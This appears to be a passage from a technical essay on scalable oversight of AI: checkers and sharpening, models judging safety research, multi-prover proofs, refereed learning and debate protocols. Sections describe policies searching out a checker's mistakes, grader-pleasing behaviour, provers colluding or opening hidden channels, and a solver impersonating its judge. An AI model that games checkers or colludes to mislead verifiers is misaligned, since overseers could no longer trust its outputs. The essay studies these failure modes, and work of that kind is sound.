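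An account of self-improvement known as sharpening would predict falling uncertainty. On this account, the model already gives some probability to the answer it would rate highest, and training on its own selections concentrates probability there. The training adds no information, but it does the sampling and choosing among many answers in advance.

The mathematics of sharpening concerns how many samples it takes to find the answer that the model rates highest. If that answer has probability p, then N samples include it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 samples when p is 1%, and about three million when p is one in a million. The highest-rated answer may still be wrong. If the model rates answers by how often it gives them, sharpening will make it nearly always right when it gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, but nearly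 always wrong when one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time.

A model may fail to benefit even when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out who does which. Eight people allow 256 combinations, but checking one only requires going through the statements. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters could teach itself to get better at puzzles with two or three people, but its own feedback was not good enough for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight. Small models failed to recognise many correct answers, and when revising their work they often changed right answers to wrong ones. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback and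 came closer to the results of training with the true answers. Size is not the whole explanation, since other studies have found self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce answers did not make it better at checking them. Training it to check answers, however, improved the answers it produced, on several benchmarks about as much as training it to produce them. Developers may therefore have to train checking deliberately, but a single model can learn both skills, as the final model of Shao and colleagues did.

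### Judging safety research

Evidence from summaries and puzzles does not show that checking is easier than producing for the properties that matter to safety. Some safety research has numerical results that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), by the forum writer frmsaul, gives resistance to jailbreaks as an example and contrasts it with whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is harder to quantify.

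*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, which is the paper's estimate of human accuracy. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. No other model was clearly better than chance.

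The errors were partly systematic. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies it got about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's overall score from 48% to 60%, but no other model benefited consistently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

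The human figure of 77% also describes the cases in which people were most likely to agree. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, little better than chance, and discussion did not raise the overall figure. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs with a large difference in score. The labels also record what researchers expected to be good research, since nobody carried out the proposals. Researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so longer study might have produced better judgements. Still, a model wrote all the proposals, while experts and models both had trouble ranking them, so checking was harder than producing in this case.

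Models seem to do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model then chose what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts and used experimental computation an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The contrast with *TASTE* is only suggestive, because the two papers tested different skills and mostly different models. It fits the idea that models can have good research judgement when they get measured results but poor judgement when they have only a written proposal.

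This is one reason to start by automating safety research that has measurable results. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that propose a way to correct a model's behaviour, train the model for about 30 minutes and test it on safety benchmarks. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark decides whether a correction works, so a person's mistaken judgement cannot let an error through. However, a model may learn to pass a benchmark without doing what its designers wanted.

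### Outputs optimised to pass

Even when checking is much easier than producing on average, the share of accepted outputs that are sound depends on which outputs the checker sees. Suppose a checker accepts 99% of sound outputs and 1% of flawed ones. If half of the outputs are sound, 99% of those it accepts are sound. On a harder task where only 1% of outputs are sound, only half of those it accepts are sound, even though its error rates are the same and the model producing the outputs has not tried to mislead it.

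A policy that does try to get flawed outputs past the checker can do much more damage. If it writes only flawed outputs and can test them privately on a copy of the checker, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes within about 300 attempts, provided the checker's mistakes are independent. The arithmetic is the same as for sharpening, but the search now finds the checker's mistakes instead of good answers. The policy doesn't need a copy of the checker if developers train it on the checker's verdicts, because training searches in a similar way. The search is easier still if the checker shares the policy's mistakes. A policy can do all this without planning to deceive. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user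 wanted.

In the puzzle with 40 numbers, addition rejects every wrong selection, so a policy can pass the check only by solving the puzzle. The check prevents cheating because it is exact, not because checking takes less work or is easier to learn than producing an answer. The reward models that improved the summaries in Swamy and colleagues' experiments had no such guarantee.

Many safety claims resemble the harder version of the puzzle, in which no selection adds up to the total. A single harmful run disproves the claim that a program never does anything harmful, but no number of harmless runs on sampled inputs proves it. Suppose a harmful function responds only to a secret 40-bit code. A million tests with random codes together have about a one in a million chance of triggering it. If a second model has found the code and gives it to the checker, the checker can confirm the harm by running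 the program once.

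## What rival or separated provers can prove to a weak verifier

Complexity theorists have studied how much a limited verifier can learn from powerful provers that may lie, including rivals that point out each other's false claims. The answer depends on how many provers there are, whether they see each other's messages and whether they argue for the same verdict. The theorems put no limit on the provers' computation, so any advantage of two provers over one can't come from extra computing power.

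### What one prover can establish

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they need as the input grows. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.

| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| NP | A yes answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time |
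| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| NEXP | Like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long, with exponential time to check it |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP and NP from NEXP, but they only conjecture that PSPACE differs from EXP and EXP from NEXP. P ≠ NP was also unproved in late November 2026. By then AI systems had settled many other questions in the field, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expected a proof soon.

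In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier that can toss coins exchanges messages with one prover of unlimited computing power. In the puzzle with 40 numbers, the prover can use this exchange to show that no selection adds up to the total. The number of selections that do equals the sum of a formula's values over all combinations of zeros and ones, so the prover has to convince the verifier that this sum is zero.

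A smaller sum shows how the verifier catches a lie. The formula t(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2 has the values 2, 2, 3 and 6 at the four combinations of 0 and 1. These add up to 13, but the prover claims 14. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a variable. The correct reply is 5x + 4, which equals 4 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. The verifier checks that the reply's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, so the lying prover has to send a different line, such as 6x + 4.

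The verifier now picks x at random from a million numbers. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right value. Otherwise, the prover is committed to a false claim about a sum over y alone. The verifier treats y the same way, then exposes the lie by calculating t once. With 40 variables, this takes 40 rounds instead of a trillion additions. Formulas with higher powers produce curves that can cross more often, so the verifier picks from a larger set.

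The class of problems that one prover can settle is called IP. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) traces this technique to 1990 work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which led to the proof that IP = PSPACE. One prover cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation. It averages over the verifier's coin tosses and chooses the prover's best reply at each turn, which gives the highest chance of acceptance that any prover could achieve.

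### Suspects in separate rooms

In a multi-prover interactive proof, a verifier questions the provers separately, as detectives question suspects, so that no prover knows what the others have been asked. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot adjust it to each other's answers. The class of problems that such proofs can settle is called MIP.

Suppose two provers claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. The map has four regions, each bordering the other three, so the claim is false. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours on both sides. It asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two regions, also picked at random. It accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer matches the first prover's colour for that region.

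The second prover sees only the name of a region, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring. Any colouring of this map with three colours gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour, and the verifier picks the border between such a pair with probability at least 1/6. The first prover must then name two different colours, so at least one of them contradicts the second prover's colouring, and the verifier asks the second prover about that region at least half the time. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/12. Their chance of passing all 100 rounds with fresh questions is at most (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 6,000.

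If the second prover could hear the first prover's question and answer, it could repeat the matching colour and pass every round. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) states the general rule that if all provers can see all messages, the model collapses to a single prover. That prover can send whatever each of the others would have sent, just as a single conversation can reproduce a workflow whose roles share one history.

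A verifier could read the whole colouring of a four-region map. Separate provers become valuable when a short program describes a map with exponentially many regions, whose colouring would be too long to read. Checking a random border would then almost never expose a single fault. The full method therefore has the provers encode the colouring so that any false one fails a large share of checks. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) describes the same division of work as in the map example, with one prover supplying all the values needed for a check and the other confirming one of them.

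Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP. Two provers and one round of questions are enough for the full class. The provers can agree on any strategy in advance, so they do not need different knowledge or skills. Two copies of one model would be enough, because the gain comes from each prover not seeing the other's questions.

Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, proved that two provers can still settle every problem in NEXP if they exchange any fixed polynomial number of bits, provided the verifier's questions are long enough. In the map example, provers who may exchange 10 bits in total could instead guess those bits in advance and be right once in 1,024 times, so the exchange can multiply their chance of success by at most 1,024. This raises the bound after 100 rounds from 1 in 6,000 to about 17%, but after 200 rounds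 the bound is still only about 1 in 35,000. If the provers can exchange three bits in every round, however, the first can tell the second which border the verifier is asking about, and the second then knows everything it needs to keep its answers consistent.

### How certain the advantage is

Two separated provers achieve more than a single prover only if PSPACE and NEXP are different. Almost all researchers believe they are, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *Open No More*, but nobody has proved it.

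Multiple provers now have a proven advantage over one in a more restricted setting, where every party can query an oracle, a black-box function, but not inspect it. In *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) constructed the first oracle for which IP and MIP differ, answering a question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis. The task is to tell whether one black-box function correlates with the Fourier transform of another. If the verifier can make only polynomially many queries, the highest probability with which a single prover can get it to accept is almost the same for correlated functions as for random ones. A quantum computer can solve the task with very few queries. In *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) showed that multiple provers can prove anything a quantum computer can work out quickly, whatever the oracle.

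This does not settle the original conjecture, because the proofs of IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP fail when oracles are present. Without an oracle, one prover can prove everything in the quantum class too.

### Provers that want opposite verdicts

In a refereed game, one prover argues for yes, the other argues for no, and the verifier referees. The game works for a problem if the prover with the right answer has a strategy that wins with high probability, whatever its rival does. The guarantee therefore holds only if that prover plays well. By contrast, the proof about separated suspects holds even if all of them lie.

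If both rivals see every message, the contest resembles a board game. Suppose one prover claims that White can force a win within 50 moves from a certain chess position. It plays White, its rival plays Black, and the referee looks at the board after at most 50 moves by each side. If the claim is true, the first prover can win against every defence; otherwise the rival can prevent the win. The referee can therefore settle a claim about an astronomical number of lines of play by following only one.

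Chen and colleagues credit Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind, with a polynomial number of moves. A single prover can handle the same class of problems, so adding a rival in a public game does not extend the class. But the game requires no coin tosses or algebra, only a rival that can find the right reply.

Rival provers can prove more when their messages to the referee are private, because the referee can question one without revealing the question to the other. Feige and Kilian showed that every problem in EXP then has a refereed game. Koller and Megiddo's 1992 algorithm for games with hidden information solves any such game in exponential time, so the class of problems with these games is exactly EXP. Gutoski notes that the class shrinks to PSPACE if the referee has only one round of questions.

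| Provers | Messages each prover sees | Problems the verifier can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One | All | PSPACE |
| Several with the same goal | All | PSPACE |
| Two or more with the same goal | Only its own | NEXP |
| Two rivals | All | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, one round | Only its own | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, many rounds | Only its own | EXP |

It has been proved that P ≠ EXP, so rival provers with private messages can settle some problems that no deterministic computer could solve alone in polynomial time. Their advantage over a single prover still depends on the conjecture that PSPACE ≠ EXP.

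A verifier can also use payment to get the truth from a team. Chen and colleagues study separated provers that share a payment and care only about its size. The verifier sets the payment from the messages it receives, and the method works if every strategy that earns the most leads to the correct answer. If misleading the verifier always reduces the team's payment by at least some fixed amount, the verifier can settle both NEXP problems and their complements, in which the "no" answers have proofs. This goes beyond MIP if, as most researchers believe, NEXP differs from the class of those complements.

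The class grows further if the loss from a wrong answer is allowed to be exponentially small, but Chen and colleagues point out that a prover who loses so little may get lazy and return a default answer. A model in training might never learn to avoid a penalty of one part in a trillion, because random variation in its rewards would hide it.

### Choosing the better of two models

Rivals can also reduce the computation needed to check work that a verifier could do itself. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same long calculation to two servers. If their results differ, it requests from both the state of the calculation halfway through. If those states match, the servers first diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. About 30 halvings narrow a billion steps to one, which the client can carry out itself.

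That method requires a fully specified calculation. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) instead use rival provers to determine which of two black-box models is closer to the truth. In their example, a researcher compares two models that predict how proteins interact, and checking even one prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them. Each prover can promote one of the models, and the guarantee assumes at least one prover is honest.

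Let the loss L of a model be the share of cases it gets wrong. For any chosen ε and β above zero, the method ensures that

Pr[L(chosen model) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(better model)] ≥ 1 − β

This is a strict requirement when both models are very accurate. If ε is 0.1 and the better model makes 1,000 mistakes in a trillion cases, the chosen model may make no more than 1,100.

Suppose two models, A and B, answer yes or no on 40-bit inputs, all equally likely. There are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and the models disagree on 1,000 of them. A is right on 700 of these and B on the other 300. Both are wrong on another 100 inputs, so A makes 400 mistakes and B makes 800. A verifier that tested random inputs would find a disagreement about once in 1.1 billion tests.

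The provers can find the 1,000 disputed inputs, but a dishonest prover that favours B might show the verifier only the 300 that B gets right. The verifier therefore needs a random sample from the complete list, and it must learn how long the list is before it can draw one.

The verifier can count the inputs on which two models disagree by a method similar to refereed delegation. Suppose the inputs have three bits and the models disagree on 011, 101 and 110, but one prover claims that there are four disagreements. The verifier asks it to divide this total, and it claims one disagreement among the inputs that start with 0 and three among those that start with 1. The honest prover points to the second group, which contains only two. The first prover then divides its three into one starting with 10 and two starting with 11, and the honest prover points to 11. The first prover must now claim a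 disagreement on both 110 and 111. The honest prover points to 111, and the verifier runs both models on that input and finds that they agree.

If a prover's total is false, its figure for at least one half of the inputs is also false, so the honest prover can keep picking a false half until a single input remains. With 40-bit inputs, this takes 40 rounds. The verifier checks each prover's total in this way, and an honest prover's total always passes. The one-prover method for sums needed a formula that could also be evaluated at values of x other than 0 and 1. When a rival can point out the false half, the verifier can check a count for any function it can query.

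To draw a sample, the verifier picks a random number i between 1 and 1,000 and asks for the i-th disputed input in numerical order. It then uses the counting method to confirm that exactly i − 1 disputed inputs come before that one. If the verifier draws 25 inputs this way and finds the correct answer for each, A is right on most of them about 98% of the time.

The same reasoning works for any two yes-or-no models. Let a be the share of disputed inputs that the better model gets wrong, so the other gets 1 − a of them wrong. Both make the same mistakes everywhere else. If the worse model's total loss is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then 1 − a exceeds (1 + ε)a, which means a is less than 1/(2 + ε). This is below one half, so a large enough sample will favour the better model. The required sample size depends on ε and β but not on how rare the disputed inputs are.

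### Settling disputes with one test

In the protein example, each of the 25 tests could be an expensive experiment. If the provers can run experiments too, the verifier asks both of them for every result and accepts a result when they agree. The first time they disagree, it runs that experiment itself, and from then on it relies only on the prover that was right, so it runs at most one experiment. If the provers have no access to the truth, the verifier has to run all the tests in the sample.

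The rule works because one prover is honest throughout. If neither is, a prover could tell the truth in the first dispute and lie afterwards. Canetti and colleagues suggest fixing this with one more test at the end, in which the verifier asks the rejected prover to identify any false result the other has given.

A single prover that favoured B could leave out inputs where B is wrong, and nobody would point them out. Canetti and colleagues state that, to reach the same precision with one prover, the verifier would need the truth at almost every input. The difference is also large when the verifier only has to choose a model whose loss is within a fixed margin η of the better one's. An earlier method with one prover needs roughly 1/η² results from the prover and 1/η results that the verifier obtains itself. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of one percentage point requires 10,000 results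 from the prover and 100 from the verifier, whereas with two provers the verifier needs to obtain only one result itself.

For predictions that can be wrong by different amounts, such as distances, the guarantee weakens from 1 + ε to 3 + ε. A single large error may outweigh many small ones, so the verifier more often samples inputs on which the two models' predictions are further apart.

The verifier must also be able to choose which input to test. Suppose it sees only random inputs with their true answers, and a dishonest prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other model were correct. The verifier cannot detect the lie until a random example falls on a disputed input, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

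### How much work the provers must do

The verifier does less work because the provers do more. If each of two black-box models outputs yes on only one randomly chosen d-bit input, a prover may have to try a large share of the 2ᵈ possible inputs to find either one.

The problem remains even when the models' code is visible. Canetti and colleagues proved this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. From any such formula, they construct two models, one that outputs yes when the variables satisfy the formula and the first variable is true, and another that outputs yes when they satisfy it and the first variable is false. A coin toss decides which model counts as the true one. If the formula has a solution, the two models differ, and the method must identify the true one at least two-thirds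 of the time. If it has no solution, both models always output no, and the method can do no better than chance. Repeating the procedure therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution, so the parties together must do roughly as much work as solving 3-SAT.

Researchers had long assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, a claim called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, though Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. With the hypothesis refuted, the argument from 3-SAT no longer shows that the provers need exponential time, but it still rules out a general polynomial-time method unless 3-SAT has one. The bound for black-box models does not depend on any conjecture.

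The structure of some models makes the provers' work feasible. For example, if each of two models depends on only 10 known bits of a 1,000-bit input, the provers need to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Where trained models may not fit the theorems

Canetti and colleagues guarantee the result only if one prover follows the protocol. They say such methods often seem to hold up when both provers are strategic and have opposed goals, and they mention a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use that gives competing parties an incentive to be truthful. Trained models might not meet either condition. If both models report the same false result, because they share a mistake or have learned to cooperate, there is no dispute, so the verifier never runs its one test. Training the models with opposed rewards makes this less likely only if each learns to expose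 the other.

An honest prover must also be capable enough to win. In the counting method, it must know the correct total for every group its rival divides. If it suspects a total is false but cannot tell which half contains the error, it cannot help the verifier. Researchers have designed debate protocols for provers with limited computing power, partly to deal with this problem.

Separated provers do not need to be honest, but someone has to enforce the separation. Agents that share files, tools or a message board may be able to communicate in ways that nobody accounted for. The verifier can also create a channel by accident if it chooses the second prover's question after reading the first prover's answer, because the question could pass information about that answer. In the map example, the verifier avoids this by picking both questions before hearing any answers.

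The verifier in these theorems tosses its coins fairly, does its arithmetic correctly and ignores everything else the provers write. The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was a language model, and a solver learned to win its votes by impersonating it. An ordinary program could run the counting method without this weakness, but only for claims with a definite right answer at each input. It could not use the method to decide which of two research plans is safer, because no test on a single input would settle a dispute.

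## Debate between models with limited computing power

Two models could argue about which of two research plans is safer until their disagreement comes down to something a person can judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. The paper's theoretical argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory is about how much of that argument still holds when their computing power is limited.

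### The game and its central claim

Two models each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning, so one gains what the other loses. Neither model is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. After training, users can use a model's answer without running the debate.

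In an example from the paper, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped too early could easily choose wrongly, so the debate continues until one model has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate never covers every consideration, but each model picks the reply that most weakens the other's case, so the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

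The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to support it with further statements, and its opponent needs to expose only one. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. For example, a judge who already believes the false answer may reject a sound argument against it.

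Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, which keeps them equally capable. Each could even read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. The second debater therefore adds a reward for exposing errors, but no knowledge. The two debaters' rewards have to be opposed, because if training rewarded both for appearing honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

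### A debate that ends in one check

Some questions can be split repeatedly until one small claim remains. Suppose a debater, the proponent, claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The proponent divides its total between the two halves of the range, and the opponent picks a half whose count is wrong. Rival provers do the same when they count the inputs on which two models disagree.

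| Range and claimed count | Claim for lower half | Claim for upper half | Opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16: seven primes | 4 | 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16: three primes | 1 | 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16: two primes | 1 | 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16: one prime | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The judge confirms that the numbers in each row add up, then checks whether 15 is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that judges need to read very little of a debate. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of it, which is 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates.

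The debaters' work is harder, because the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. Counting the primes of up to 200 bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any real debater could carry out.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the problem that limited computing power causes, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem and had met in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find.

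One example is a debate about RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. The proponent claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which, and no publicly known method can do that efficiently. If the opponent guesses, the proponent splits the range again. The opponent would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to arrive at a factor.

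Making the debaters equally capable does not help, because the proponent can't locate the error either. Reading its activations would reveal that it represents the conclusion as false, but not which step to attack. Refuting the dishonest argument would take an infeasible amount of computation, even though constructing it took little.

If a judge distrusts any long argument that the opponent says contains an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can discredit a sound argument by making the same claim. Spot checks hardly help the judge tell the two cases apart, because they find no errors in a sound argument and almost never find one in a flawed argument.

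Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example itself would defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. They are more worried about the physics arguments. To build one, a debater picks a related statement that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues from that statement, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably introduced several false assumptions and can derive whatever it likes from them, even though it doesn't know which assumptions are false.

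Honest arguments were also long. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. If each of 30 steps independently had a 99% chance of being right, all 30 would be right only 74% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find the flaw in an argument. The argument must be either short enough to search or so robust that its conclusion is false only if many steps are false. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

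### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the proponent must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An opponent that can predict how people would judge each step will find the error by going through the steps, even if the proponent had unlimited computing power. The honest side therefore does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

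People do not always agree, so one version has the proponent state a probability for each judgment. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The proponent excludes one study because it estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the proponent wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

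Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The protocol therefore assumes that shifting every probability by at most δ changes the chance of a given final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K² but does not depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published formula still gives about 20 million judgments, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

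The protocol avoids obfuscation by giving up most of the efficiency of recursion. If every claim depends on ten others and the argument is ten levels deep, the proponent has to write out ten billion statements at the lowest level, whereas a recursive debate would visit only one of them.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursion but no longer relies on the opponent to find the flaw. The proponent, called the prover, splits its claim into q sub-claims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The models debate that sub-claim in the next round, and a person judges the final sub-claim.

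The prover gains in proportion to the size of an error if it is right about the error's direction, and loses otherwise. The estimator receives the opposite payoff. There is no human verdict before the last round, so in earlier rounds the estimator's probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims.

In the factoring example, the prover could divide the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten sub-claims is false. The estimator can treat each as equally likely to be the false one, giving each a 90% chance of being true and the original claim a 0% chance. Suppose the prover picks an interval at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person could judge that sub-claim immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the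 other time, for an average of zero. It could do better only if it knew something about where the factor was.

The paper proves that for every prover there is an estimator that limits what the prover can gain from false answers, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computation than the prover. The extra computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about 1,500 for three sub-claims and more than ten billion for ten, so q has to be small. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training might not find it.

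An honest prover can suffer from the same tactic. If ten sub-claims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still say that exactly one is false. Its verdict on the conclusion is then completely wrong, while each of its other probabilities is off by only 0.1. The protocol therefore needs arguments that are ρ-stable, which means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

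Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρε

In this example ρ is 10, because errors of 0.1 are enough to overturn the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability that had caused an error in the original main theorem.

The protocol rejects a true claim if no sufficiently stable argument supports it. This makes it less useful but does not lead it to accept false claims. Barnes, commenting on a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), said that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. In those examples, it was hard to tell dishonest arguments from equally fragile honest ones, and the new protocol rejects both.

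### Sampling the sub-claims that matter

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proponent splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

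Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The proponent says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the proponent must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the two thirds then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being one of these. But if the proponent says that 50 of 99 papers are correct and support the claim, a single false description could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

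Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if changing the proponent's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

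fbs = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive set

The opponent picks sub-claim i, which has weight tᵢ, with probability tᵢ/fbs. If the conclusion is false, correcting all of the proponent's false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive set. The weights in a sensitive set add up to at least 1, so the opponent picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/fbs.

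If the protocol allows a sensitivity of at most ρ, a false answer leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. Over d rounds, the opponent catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table applies this bound to majority votes over 99 papers, assuming that each sub-claim depends on a similar vote, with three levels in total.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | Chance of picking a false one | Debates needed on average to catch a lie, three levels |
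|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |

These are upper limits, since a proponent may make more false statements than necessary. Checking every statement at the lowest level would take 99³ (about 970,000) judgments.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning that following the rules is best for each side whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a good reply to it. The new guarantee also holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average across questions. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train. However, the difference in reward between honesty and lying can be slight. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lying proponent may win 63 of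 64 debates, so training may need to combine the results of many debates before the penalty is noticeable.

The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliable checking needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ. The proof combines the opponent and the judge into one checker that sees the whole argument. There must be some set of judgments that the checker rarely consults but that would reverse the conclusion if they changed. Changing only those judgments makes the conclusion false, but the checker usually sees no difference. The bound includes judgments that the opponent predicts for itself, so it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where a person may judge only one step but the opponent has to examine them all.

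An honest opponent in this protocol solves a small optimisation problem and draws a random number, without having to decide whether any sub-claim is true. An ordinary program could do this, so the second debater is unnecessary when the argument is robust enough.

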